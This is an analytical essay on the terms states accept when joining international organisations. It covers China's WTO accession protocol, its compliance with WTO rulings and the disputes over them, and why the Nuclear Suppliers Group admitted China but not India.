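An applicant can refuse in this way because the package doesn't bind it until it ratifies. Vanuatu, which the United Nations then classed as a least developed country, also lost relatively little by staying out. Many rich countries charge low or zero tariffs on such states' exports whether or not they belong to the WTO. In the joining condition set out earlier, the value of staying outside was close to the value of membership, so even moderate concessions could make joining a bad deal.

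But Vanuatu's market was so small that members lost little while it stayed away, so the halt put hardly any pressure on them. Its eventual entry doesn't prove that it had come to like the terms. Neighbouring Tonga and Samoa joined in the meantime, so Vanuatu may have joined defensively, as Gruber suggests many developing countries did when they took up free trade. Mexico's president also broke off nearly completed talks, in 1979, to show independence from the United States, and Mexico joined seven years later.

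### Do demanding terms benefit the state that accepts them?

Defenders of demanding terms reply that such terms help reformers in the applicant's government lock in changes they already wanted. A government or its successor can cancel a reform made unilaterally, but reversing one written into WTO entry terms is riskier because other members can bring a dispute and retaliate. Reformers can also use the prospect of secure export markets to win over domestic opponents. Critics answer that members demand what suits their own companies and leave poorer states less room to choose their policies.

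Several studies find that states that found it harder to join gained more from membership. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argue that the more an applicant must change its policies to join, the more it benefits. Some states joined within days and liberalised nothing, while others negotiated for over a decade and had to liberalise a great deal. Allee and Scalera expect trade to grow more for the second group.

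Tang and Wei compared the change in economic growth in developing countries that joined the GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001 with the change in countries that had not joined. Of the 25 that negotiated their entry, 18 grew faster after joining than before, compared with only 8 of 17 former colonies that entered automatically. By the third year, investment as a share of the economy had risen by about 18 per cent from its earlier level in the countries that negotiated, and by a statistically insignificant 3 per cent in the former colonies.

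Both groups received the same right to members' tariffs, so better access to foreign markets is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This suggests that the reforms contributed. The gains were also larger in badly governed countries, as one would expect if outside commitments partly made up for weak institutions at home.

*WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021) extended the analysis to 32 late joiners and found their economies 30 per cent larger five years after entry, compared with about 20 per cent in the earlier work. A 2024 study by Brotto and colleagues covers 150 economies from 1951 to 2019 and measures each applicant's progress by the share of members' questions it had answered. Negotiating entry added an estimated 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, though the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimated gain was about 2.1 points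 where negotiations lasted longer than the median of nine years, and 0.5 points where they were shorter.

The main reason to doubt that the terms of entry caused later growth is that many applicants were likely to recover somewhat whatever they negotiated. In the five years before applying, the WTO's late joiners saw their economies shrink by an average of about 2 per cent a year, and many of these countries were former communist states emerging from economic collapse. Tang and Wei find that growth also rose in the first two years after joining among entrants that had not been communist, but the effect tends to be larger among the former communist ones. Brotto and colleagues found no effect when they reassigned their measure to random countries, which is evidence against a worldwide trend but not against a recovery specific to the applicants.

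The studies also leave out applicants that found the terms ruinous and did not join, so their averages cover only states that did. The growth estimates do not separate the effects of WTO-plus obligations from those of reforms that the ordinary rules would have required anyway. All of a late joiner's extra growth might therefore come from the ordinary reforms.

Individual cases support both sides. Members pushed Viet Nam in a direction its government already favoured. When they pressed it in 2003 over its treatment of foreign investors, the government replied that it was already considering a single enterprise law for foreign and domestic investors. It passed a new investment law in 2005, two years before joining. In Comoros, by contrast, the government was at first reluctant to end a state company's monopoly on rice imports. Members raised the matter repeatedly until a presidential decree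 abolished the monopoly in June 2023.

The lock-in argument also assumes that a government wants to bind itself and its successors. Only 12 of 34 late joiners had the same leader in power at application and at entry. Most leaders who completed the process had therefore inherited it, and may have wanted the reforms more or less than those who began it. Lock-in can explain why some governments accept demanding terms, but not why members ask for them. Pelc found that members demand more from applicants with more valuable markets, which suggests that members are mostly looking after their own exporters.

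## What did China accept when it joined the World Trade Organization, and did it comply?

China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, after 15 years of talks. It agreed to many terms that no other member had accepted. Few late joiners had as much to gain from open markets, and none had as much power to resist other governments after joining.

Governments still disagree about whether China has kept the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, posted that "years of engagement and pressure failed to change Beijing's approach". *Shanghai signs deals, Washington signs sanctions* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted the post and replied that China's imports had grown 23.6 per cent in the first ten months of the year. Neither claim settles whether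 China complied. Imports can grow while a country breaks its commitments, and keeping its "approach" was a breach only if China had promised to change it.

### From the 1986 request to entry in 2001

China was one of the original parties to the GATT, but the Nationalist government withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland. In July 1986 the government in Beijing asked to resume China's place, and members set up a working party the following March, according to the WTO working party's final report. Western governments froze the talks after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China then tried to settle its terms in time to be a founding member of the WTO, but it missed the deadline and applied as a new member in December 1995.

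Existing members mainly wanted to open China's market to their exporters, banks and insurers, and to protect their makers of textiles, steel and tyres from Chinese competitors. They also doubted that the ordinary rules would work in an economy where the state still owned most large companies. For example, a lower tariff on wheat achieves little if the only company allowed to import wheat takes orders from a ministry.

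China's agreement with the United States set most of the terms of its entry. Premier Zhu Rongji offered large concessions in Washington in April 1999, but President Clinton turned the deal down. American officials then published the Chinese offer, which gave Zhu's opponents in Beijing specific concessions to attack. In May, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended the talks. The two governments signed on 15 November 1999. China agreed to cut its average industrial tariff from about 25 per cent to about 9 per cent, and its tariffs on cars from 80–100 per cent to 25 per cent. It also agreed to let the United States use two special protections against Chinese exports, one for 12 years and the other for 15.

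In return, the United States made permanent the normal low tariffs that Chinese goods had paid since 1980. Under a 1974 law on trade with communist countries, the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could try to stop it. WTO members must give each other such treatment unconditionally. If Congress had kept the yearly renewal, the United States would have had to withhold WTO treatment from China, as it did from Georgia and Mongolia, and American companies could have lost many of the concessions just negotiated. The House of Representatives approved permanent normal trade relations by 237 votes to 197 in May 2000, and the Senate followed in September. Ministers meeting in Doha approved China's entry on 10 November 2001.

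Zhu and President Jiang Zemin had their own reasons for conceding so much. They were already closing and merging state companies, which left millions of workers without jobs, and the ministries in charge of protected industries such as telecommunications opposed foreign competition. A binding promise to foreign governments made these reforms harder for the ministries to block or reverse. The leadership also saw joining as a chance to clear out old regulations and improve the courts.

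But lock-in explains only part of the deal. Reformers could use a tariff cut or a rule on state companies against opponents at home, but they gained nothing from the special restrictions on Chinese exports, which China accepted as a condition of entry. Lock-in also works only if successors feel bound, and Zhu left office in March 2003, 15 months after China joined.

### What China signed

Most protocols of accession have a main text of no more than two pages, nearly all of it standard. China's has 11 pages and nine annexes, and it incorporates 143 paragraphs of the working party's report, as the trade lawyer Julia Ya Qin describes in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the WTO Legal System* (2003). Much of this repeats ordinary WTO rules, but some of it imposes "WTO-plus" obligations, which go beyond those rules. Qin calls other terms "WTO-minus" because they let other members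 restrict Chinese goods in ways the ordinary rules would forbid.

Several of the WTO-plus obligations concern openness. China must give the public a chance to comment on nearly all trade measures before they take effect. It must answer questions about them from any person or company, normally within 30 days. It must also translate every such measure, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days after it takes effect. Qin thought China was almost certain to breach some of these duties because more than 20 national bodies, as well as provincial governments, could make rules.

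That prediction has been fairly accurate. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported late translations in 2002, and USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still has separate headings for translations, public comment and the enquiry point. Failing to meet such a duty is a breach, but it may reveal more about how unrealistic the duty was than about China's intentions.

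Other obligations concern how China runs its economy. China promised to let markets set prices in every sector, with listed exceptions including tobacco, salt and medicines. It promised that state companies would buy and sell on commercial grounds alone, and that the government would not influence their commercial decisions "directly or indirectly" except as WTO rules allow. It also promised not to make foreign companies hand over technology to get their investments approved. Qin describes the commitments on investment as the first of their kind in the WTO.

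The most litigated terms are in the protocol, the main part of the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). Paragraph 11.3, which has no end date, requires China to abolish all taxes on exports except those on products listed in an annex and certain fees that GATT Article VIII allows.

Section 16 created a safeguard against Chinese goods alone. A member normally has to show that rising imports are causing or threatening "serious injury" to its producers before it can restrict them, and must then restrict them from all countries. Against China, it needed to show only "material injury", a lower standard. If 60 days of talks failed, it could restrict imports of the product from China alone. China could not retaliate for two years if those imports had risen only relative to the market, or for three if they had risen in absolute terms. Other members could then restrict the same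 product if the first restriction diverted it to them.

The best-known use of this safeguard came in 2009, when President Obama imposed an extra tariff on Chinese tyres that started at 35 per cent and fell in steps over three years. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost in 2011. The safeguard lapsed in December 2013.

Section 15 of the protocol changed the rules on dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. A member may charge an extra duty to cancel the difference. By the usual test, a Chinese company that sold a bicycle for $100 both at home and abroad would not be dumping. But under section 15 an investigator could disregard Chinese prices unless the company clearly showed that market conditions prevailed in its industry. If the investigator decided from costs in another country that the bicycle should sell for $150,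 the company would face a duty of up to 50 per cent. Under the protocol's terms, the key sentence of this provision, paragraph 15(a)(ii), expired 15 years after China joined.

Two lesser-known terms on subsidies have no end date. One makes it easier to treat subsidies to state companies as "specific", which is normally a condition for acting against a subsidy. The other means that in some cases investigators can measure the benefit of a Chinese subsidy against prices outside China.

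Section 18 of the protocol required a special review of China's compliance in each of its first eight years as a member, and a final one in year ten. Sixteen WTO committees and councils took part, followed by the General Council, which could make recommendations. By comparison, the WTO then reviewed the trade policies of its four largest traders only every two years. But the first review ended in December 2002 without conclusions or recommendations. China had refused to give written answers to written questions from the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada, arguing that the protocol did not require it to. The review burdened China and caused it some embarrassment, but gave other members no new way to make it comply.

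| Special term | Duration in the protocol | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on most export taxes (11.3) | No end date | In force |
| Public comment, replies and translations | No end date | In force |
| Market pricing and independence of state companies | No end date | In force |
| Special subsidy rules (10.2 and 15(b)) | No end date | In force |
| Special textile safeguard | To the end of 2008 | Lapsed |
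| Yearly review (18) | Eight yearly reviews and one in year ten | Ended in 2011 |
| Product-specific safeguard (16) | 12 years | Lapsed in December 2013 |
| Special anti-dumping method (15(a)(ii)) | 15 years | Lapsed in December 2016, effect disputed |

Most of China's continuing duties have no end date, while most of the special rights other members had to restrict Chinese exports did. In the model set out earlier, the duties raise the cost of complying, C, and the restrictions lower the value of membership, V. Both make a state less willing to comply, but the burden from the restrictions was due to shrink over time.

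Qin's main objection is that the protocol and the report, which run to hundreds of pages, give no reason for China to have different rules. Qin finds the obligations on market pricing easy to justify, because trade rules assume a market economy. Qin finds the extra obligations on openness harder to justify, because many developing countries had similar problems, and those on investment even harder, because the WTO had no general rules on most investment. Qin infers that the main reason for the different rules was China's importance in world trade.

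*The WTO-Plus Obligations* defends such terms on the grounds that every applicant negotiates case by case and that the legal system keeps developing. This explains why two late joiners might have different duties, but it is a weaker explanation of why founding members need not accept the same ones. Qin (2014), in *The Conundrum of WTO Accession Protocols*, treats that difference between founding and later members as unique to the WTO among international organisations.

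### Raw materials and rare earths

In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico complained about Chinese limits on exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke, magnesium and zinc. China taxed some of these exports and set quotas on others. Such limits keep more of a material in China, which makes it cheaper for Chinese factories and more expensive for their foreign competitors.

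China could hardly deny charging taxes that paragraph 11.3 prohibited, so it relied on the general exceptions in GATT Article XX. These allow a member to depart from a rule for reasons such as protecting health or conserving resources that can run out. China argued that mining and processing these materials caused pollution and used up its reserves.

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals body, ruled in January 2012 that the wording of the protocol did not allow China to use these exceptions to defend export taxes at all. Paragraph 11.3 names two exceptions, the products in the annex and the fees under Article VIII, and does not mention Article XX. It also lacks the reference to the GATT as a whole that appears in the two paragraphs just before it. In an earlier case about books and films, the Appellate Body had let China invoke the exception for public morals because paragraph 5.1, on the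 right to import and export, begins by preserving China's right to regulate trade consistently with the WTO Agreement. It found no similar wording in 11.3.

The quotas, by contrast, broke an ordinary GATT rule, so China could invoke the exceptions. It lost because it had not shown that it was restricting its own industry's use of the materials in a comparable way, as a genuine conservation policy would.

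Most members can tax exports such as zinc for any reason, including protectionism, while China can tax only the exports listed in the annex, even when it aims to reduce pollution. Qin (2012), in *The Predicament of China's "WTO-Plus" Obligation to Eliminate Export Duties*, regarded the rulings as important for policy as well as law. China could still tax or limit mining itself, which is usually a better way to protect the environment because it affects Chinese and foreign buyers alike. But it had lost a policy tool that other governments kept, and regaining it under the WTO's procedures would be very difficult.

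China removed the taxes and quotas at issue by the start of 2013. By then it was defending a second case, which the United States, the European Union and Japan had brought in March 2012 over its limits on exports of tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths. Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, batteries and electronics, and China mined more than 90% of the world's supply at the time.

China's new argument was that because its protocol is "an integral part" of the WTO Agreement, paragraph 11.3 belonged with the GATT's rules on trade in goods, and the GATT's exceptions must therefore cover it. The panel rejected this in March 2014, although one of its three members would have let China invoke the exceptions. In August the Appellate Body upheld the result. It held that the "integral part" clause makes the protocol binding but does not settle how each promise relates to each of the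 other agreements. Judges must work that out case by case from the text and context. The rare earth quotas failed too, because they favoured Chinese users over foreign ones and did not work as conservation measures.

China abolished the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes in May 2015. It then taxed rare earths where they were mined and kept limits on production, which was much closer to what the judges had said it could do.

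China therefore carried out both rulings, even though it had good reason to resent the WTO-plus obligation they enforced. But it had also kept the rare earth taxes for more than three years after the first ruling made the meaning of paragraph 11.3 clear. In 2016 the United States and the European Union complained about export taxes on other materials, including cobalt, copper and graphite. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a member that loses a case pays nothing for the years it broke the rule. China could wait for each complaint, benefit from the taxes in the meantime, and still have a good record of obeying rulings.

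The rulings also did not end China's power over these metals. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, citing national security. Licences can restrict supply as effectively as a quota, and the WTO's security exception makes them harder to challenge.

### The quarrel over section 15

China expected the special anti-dumping method to end on 11 December 2016. The United States and the European Union continued to disregard Chinese prices, and on 12 December China filed complaints against both.

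Only paragraph 15(a)(ii) of the protocol expired, and China and its opponents disagreed about what this changed. The paragraph had allowed investigators to disregard Chinese prices when a company could not prove that its industry worked on market terms. China argued that nothing else authorised the practice, so investigators now had to treat Chinese companies like any others. Its opponents pointed out that the rest of section 15(a) remained. The section's opening words still mention methods not based on Chinese prices, and paragraph 15(a)(i) still describes companies proving that market conditions prevail. In their view, the expiry had not made China a market economy.

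Both readings have a weakness. China's makes it odd that the drafters left so much of the section in place, while its opponents' makes it hard to see what China gained on the date it had waited 15 years for.

No WTO ruling settled whether other members could keep treating China as a non-market economy. In December 2017 the European Union replaced its list of non-market economies with a method that it can use against any country whose prices it finds "significantly distorted" by the state. It immediately published its first report on such distortions, which was about China. The United States decided in 2017 to go on treating China as a non-market economy. China pursued only its case against the European Union as far as a panel. In June 2019 it asked the panel to suspend its work, and Reuters reported that a confidential draft ruling had gone against China. The panel's authority lapsed in June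 2020 because WTO rules end it after 12 months of suspension.

China may well have misread the clause, but dropping the case does not prove it, since governments also drop cases for other reasons. Either way, the episode weakens any claim that temporary entry terms will feel temporary to the state that accepts them. The protocol set a clear date but did not specify what rule would apply afterward, and Chinese exporters still faced much the same treatment under different legal arguments.

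### How far did China carry out rulings?

The easiest way to measure China's compliance is to look at how it responded to other members' complaints. *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO* (Bacchus, Lester and Zhu, 2018) counts 41 complaints between 2004 and 2018, covering 27 separate matters because several governments often complained about the same thing. Five matters were still pending, 12 had been fully litigated, and 10 had ended in a settlement or because the complainant did not continue after China changed the measure.

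China took some step towards opening its market in every completed matter but one, which the complainant did not pursue. Bacchus and colleagues found no case in which China had ignored a ruling. By contrast, they say, the United States did not comply with a ruling on its cotton subsidies, and the European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing its case.

"Some step" is a low standard, though. In several cases China complied only after a second complaint about its response to the first ruling, and in others the winning complainants said that China had not complied but did not pursue the matter. Weihuan Zhou's book *China's Implementation of the Rulings of the World Trade Organization* (2019) also finds that the dispute system has largely been effective in cases against China. However, Zhou shows how China used the discretion that rulings left it, and often did little more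 than they strictly required.

In *Paper Compliance* (2014), Timothy Webster credits China with a strong record of changing the laws and regulations that judges ruled against, but doubts how much these changes opened its markets to foreign companies. Bank cards are the clearest example. In 2012 a panel ruled against rules that favoured China UnionPay, a domestic company, in processing card payments. China withdrew the rules the following year, but did not license a foreign card network to process domestic payments until June 2020, when it approved an American Express joint venture. By then most Chinese consumers were paying by phone, through two Chinese companies.

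The dispute over books and films, which China lost in January 2010, shows a different limit on compliance. China had allowed only state companies to import them. Qin wrote that China would have to restructure its censorship system to comply, and was apparently unwilling to do so. In 2012 it agreed with the United States to raise the number of foreign films admitted each year on revenue-sharing terms from 20 to 34, and to pay their makers a larger share of ticket sales. The state kept control of which films people could see, although the settlement appears in a count of cases as a step towards an open market.

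Counts of cases also miss conduct that nobody has challenged or can prove. In 2022 the European Union complained that China was blocking goods from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. China had published no order to block the goods, and a panel has little to examine when a government gives instructions by telephone. The European Union suspended its case in January 2024.

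Taken together, the cases suggest that China usually changes a specific, published measure after it loses a case over it, at least as reliably as the United States or the European Union does. It does much less to change the policy behind the measure.

China still made wider legal changes. A 2018 Chinese government white paper reported that the central government had reviewed more than 2,300 laws and regulations, and local governments about 190,000, to bring them into line with WTO rules. China also trained its own trade lawyers. According to *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, by October 2021 China had brought 22 cases, defended 47 and joined 190 as a third party. *China's Rise, the U.S., and the WTO* notes that China defends its conduct by arguing about what WTO law requires rather than rejecting that law.

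### Did China break the bargain?

The American government has judged China's record harshly. Bacchus and colleagues note that as early as 2018 USTR called China's entry on the terms of 2001 a mistake. When USTR released its report for 2024, Ambassador Katherine Tai complained that after 23 years China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" that ran counter to the WTO's norms (USTR, 2025). The report for 2025, issued in March 2026, lists complaints about industrial plans, state companies, technology transfer and excess capacity, among many others. *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (The Star, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a senior American trade official accused Beijing of seeking global dominance in entire industrial sectors.

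In an earlier report, described in *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, USTR itself attributed the "vast majority" of the harm to the daily workings of China's state-led economy, and much less to breaches of existing WTO rules. On that account, the main complaint is that China did not become the kind of economy its partners expected.

Some scholars who are critical of China agree on this point. Mark Wu's *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016) acknowledges that China has "willingly complied" when the WTO has ruled against it, a passage that Bacchus and colleagues quote. Wu also describes an economy in which the state controls the largest companies and banks, a planning agency steers investment, and the Communist Party chooses senior managers. Private companies compete fiercely but depend on the same network. The negotiators who wrote WTO rules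 in the early 1990s did not have such a system in mind.

The rules on subsidies illustrate Wu's point. They cover money that comes from a government or a "public body". If a state-owned steelmaker sells cheap steel to a carmaker, the sale can count as a subsidy only if the steelmaker is a public body. In 2011, in a case China had brought against the United States, the Appellate Body ruled that a state-owned company is a public body only if it has or exercises governmental authority. An investigator therefore has to show how the state uses its influence over each company, and much of that influence runs through party channels that outsiders cannot see.

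Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir, in *China and the WTO* (2021), argue that the founders of the trading system shared a liberal understanding of the economy that they never fully wrote down. Members assumed that China would come to share it and did not turn enough of it into clear obligations when they had the chance. Mavroidis and Sapir therefore want members to negotiate new rules on state companies and forced technology transfer, and think tariffs are a poor substitute.

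This account is a little too favorable to China. The protocol did contain promises about market prices, technology transfer and the independence of state companies, and the last was very broad. China may well be breaking that written promise if party officials tell a state company what to buy, but complainants have made little use of it. Bacchus and colleagues argue more generally that governments have overlooked many possible cases, including some on technology transfer and subsidies. This may be partly because companies operating in China are afraid to give evidence and partly because "influence" over a state company is hard to prove. The broadest promises were the most valuable to the founding members but also the hardest to enforce. A tax on zinc exports is easier to prove because it is printed in a customs schedule.

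The evidence also suggests that the entry terms locked in only some of China's reforms. Tariff cuts and the right to trade lasted because foreign companies could see at once if China withdrew them. The state's retreat from industry was less durable. In 2015, leaders who had not negotiated the terms and had different aims introduced the industrial plan Made in China 2025.

China has since made a concession on one old complaint. Developing countries can claim "special and differential treatment", meaning lighter obligations or longer deadlines, and the United States objected for years that the world's second-largest economy should not have it. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new treatment of this kind in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the rights it already has, but these were always limited. Its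 entry terms, for example, capped one allowance for farm subsidies at 8.5 per cent of the value of production, compared with 10 per cent for other developing countries. China therefore gave up little, but its decision removed an excuse for blocking new rules.

China's government answers American criticism by saying that the United States breaks the rules too, an argument that has grown stronger with time. China's Ministry of Commerce has published yearly reports on American compliance since 2023. In the 2025 report, the ministry accuses Washington of trade bullying and double standards (MOFCOM, 2025).

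Part of this charge is true. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods without first winning a WTO case, citing technology transfer among other things. A WTO panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, and American officials called the WTO "completely inadequate" for dealing with China, according to AFP's *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations* (2020). The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few judges to hear the case because the United States had blocked new appointments. It has now blocked them 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. It has also kept the first of the tariffs, which cover about $50 billion of goods, as Law360's *USTR Keeps China Tariffs After Industry Push For Extension* reports.

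Even before the appeals stopped, the United States did not always comply with rulings. In 2019 a WTO arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American exports a year because the United States had not corrected anti-dumping methods that judges had ruled against.

American conduct gives China less reason to comply now, but it cannot explain why China kept a state-led economy, because Made in China 2025 came before both the tariffs and the collapse of the Appellate Body. China has supported a substitute appeals system for willing members, which the United States has not joined. But when a panel ruled in 2023 against the tariffs China had imposed in response to American duties on steel and aluminium, China also appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges left.

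## Why did the Nuclear Suppliers Group admit China and not India?

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, two and a half years after it entered the WTO. Unlike at the WTO, it accepted only the guidelines that every member follows. India applied in 2016 and still hasn't been admitted. One reason is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China first did so in 1964 and India in 1974. The other main reason is that China was already a member when India applied, so it could block the application.

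### What the founders promised France

India made its 1974 nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025) reports that the two governments agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed and that the reactor had no safeguards. The United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, and Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts that Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced exporters, and he chose the meeting.

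France was the hardest to recruit. It had refused to sign the NPT, and it feared that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves". But West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without it. In April 1975, a week before the first meeting in London, Kissinger assured the French that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not apply to contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be confidential. The consensus rule later gave China a veto over India's admission. The exemption for existing contracts set a precedent for the one China used to go on selling reactors to Pakistan.

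France soon used the consensus rule to block a requirement that Canada wanted. Under it, exporters would have insisted on full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a buyer's nuclear material. British officials believed in the summer of 1975 that four of the seven governments supported this and that two more would go along if France did. France refused because it saw the requirement as a way of imposing the NPT's obligations on countries that had rejected the treaty. The guidelines the seven governments agreed on that November required inspection only of the exported items and the material produced with them.

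Like France, West Germany and Britain had doubts. *Aspects of the Global Nuclear Order in the 1970s* (Maddux, Lüscher and colleagues, 2019) reports Isabelle Anstey's finding, from her history of the 1970s talks, that West German officials suspected the Americans and Soviets of colluding to restrict German exports. Britain opposed some of the restrictions that the United States wanted.

In November 1975 the founders discussed inviting developing "customer" countries, which they thought could include India and Pakistan, but decided nothing. They left out Australia because inviting one uranium supplier would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. The United States hesitated over Brazil, partly because it did not want the Soviet Union to learn about US talks with the Brazilians. By 1977 the group had 15 members, all industrialised countries from the two Cold War blocs or neutral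 Europe.

By then, leaks to the press had exposed the secret meetings, and developing countries were complaining of a cartel. The members responded by giving their guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254. The full group then did not meet again until March 1991. France said another meeting would only revive the complaints, and the Carter administration had turned its attention to a separate study of nuclear fuel.

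Stewart argues that this gap caused problems. As early as 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also power the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Without a working group of suppliers, British officials had to ask other manufacturing countries one at a time to stop selling them.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the members back together. France decided in 1991 to join the NPT, which removed the old obstacle to full-scope safeguards. In Warsaw on 3 April 1992, the group agreed to require them of every buyer that was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state. By then, every member either had that status or had accepted such inspections, so the rule did not disrupt trade among them. The rule exempted exports essential to the safety of existing plants and, as NTI notes, contracts drawn up on or before the day of the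 decision.

The rule most affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never signed the NPT. India has nuclear weapons, but SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, explains that it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. To buy a reactor, India would have had to let inspectors into the plants that supplied its weapons programme, which in practice meant giving the programme up.

### How the group admits a member

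The group replaced its 1993 admission procedure in 2001. *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an analysis by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA that argues India's case, reproduces both texts. Under the new procedure, an applicant must first send its letter of adherence and then tell the group's chair that it wants to join. The chair consults the members. If all of them accept in writing, the applicant exchanges diplomatic notes with each one and becomes a member.

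Members are also to weigh five "factors to be considered". A new member should

- be able to supply goods on the group's lists, or have them pass through its territory;
- act in accordance with the guidelines;
- have export controls with a basis in law;
- belong to the NPT, one of four regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones, or an equivalent agreement, comply with it fully and, "as appropriate", have full-scope safeguards in force;
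- support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

India clearly fails the fourth factor. But the United States argued in a paper for the group's 2011 meeting that the factors are matters to consider and that an applicant need not satisfy all of them. The paper, quoted in IDSA's *India and NSG*, offered members two ways to admit India. They could rewrite the factors to describe India's situation, or admit India without changing them. The wording of the factors supports the American reading, but this makes little practical difference because any member can refuse its consent for any reason.

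Each new member can veto later applicants. The founders could choose the first late joiners based only on whether those states would follow the rules. Since then, members have also had to consider whom a new member would keep out, and they cannot remove its veto without its agreement.

### Three critics who joined

Argentina and Brazil had rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and each had built an enrichment plant outside international inspection. South Africa had made six nuclear weapons. All three had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group by 1996.

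In each case the important changes came before entry and had other causes. Elected governments replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The two countries began opening their nuclear plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency, which a US congressman had helped inspire. South Africa's government dismantled its nuclear weapons as the Cold War and its own rule were ending, and joined the NPT in 1991.

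In June 1993 the group had 29 members and was considering applications from Argentina and South Africa, according to a British file summarised in Nonproarchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023). Argentina was still outside the NPT, but it and Brazil had negotiated an agreement with the IAEA and their joint agency to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The agreement took effect in March 1994, and the group admitted Argentina the following month, nearly a year before Argentina joined the NPT. The group admitted South Africa in 1995 and Brazil in 1996, two years before Brazil joined the treaty.

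Argentina is a weaker precedent for admitting India than India's supporters suggest. They cite its admission as proof that the group does not insist on the NPT, but before Argentina accepted the treaty, it had already accepted the treaty's main practical demand, inspection of all its nuclear facilities, which India has not done.

It is harder to say what Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gained by joining. Argentina won a contract in 2000 to build a research reactor in Australia, but it had been exporting such reactors before it joined. South Africa's nuclear isolation ended, though probably more because it gave up its weapons than because it became a member. The clearest gain was a say in the rules. From 2004 the European Union wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that had accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and President Bush made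 a similar proposal. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted one. When the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, it agreed to treat their joint inspection agency as a substitute for the time being. As members, they could insist on this rather than only protest from outside.

### China joins and keeps selling reactors to Pakistan

China had joined the NPT in 1992 as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so nobody expected it to accept full-scope safeguards. It was also a growing exporter that could undercut the group's rules from outside, so members had good reason to want it in. Applicants had to adhere to the group's guidelines before applying, but China wrote that it would follow them only "once admitted into NSG". According to IDSA, the group overlooked the difference.

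Pakistan was the main difficulty. It had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT, and China was its main supplier of reactors. In December 1991, a few months before the Warsaw decision, China contracted to build a first power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab. It signed for a second in May 2004, weeks before it became a member. Both deals were grandfathered, because the full-scope condition covers only agreements that a late joiner draws up after it adheres to the guidelines. This exemption makes joining easier, but it also encourages an applicant to sign as many deals as it can beforehand.

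The later dispute turns on what China told the group in 2004. A US State Department cable of November 2008, which IDSA quotes, gives a specific list:

- construction of the second Chashma reactor;
- fuel and lifetime support for both Chashma reactors;
- heavy water and safety services for an older power reactor in Karachi;
- fuel and safety services for two research reactors.

According to the cable, China mentioned no other projects that it had promised to undertake in the future.

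The cable came shortly after Pakistan's foreign minister had announced that China would help build two more reactors. Firm evidence of the projects came later. In *Moving forward on China, Pakistan and the NSG* (2011), the analyst Mark Hibbs recalls that at an exhibition in Beijing in March 2010 he saw a Chinese state company's display panel listing two new reactors at Chashma. The group has no inspectors, and a member's customers may learn of its plans before the other members do.

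The sale was among the main issues when the members met in New Zealand that June, and the Carnegie Endowment (2010) described it as a violation of international rules on nuclear trade. China maintained that a long-standing agreement with Pakistan also covered the new reactors. It built them, and they began operating in 2016 and 2017. Work began in 2015 on the first of two reactors near Karachi, each more than three times the size of those at Chashma, and both were running by 2022. Construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma, about the size of the Karachi ones, started at the end of 2024.

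Members objected that Pakistan did not meet the group's central condition of supply, and that the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran and Libya. They also objected that if one member could decide for itself that an old agreement covered new reactors, others could do the same. In China's defence, all the power reactors it has supplied to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan makes plutonium for weapons in separate reactors at Khushab.

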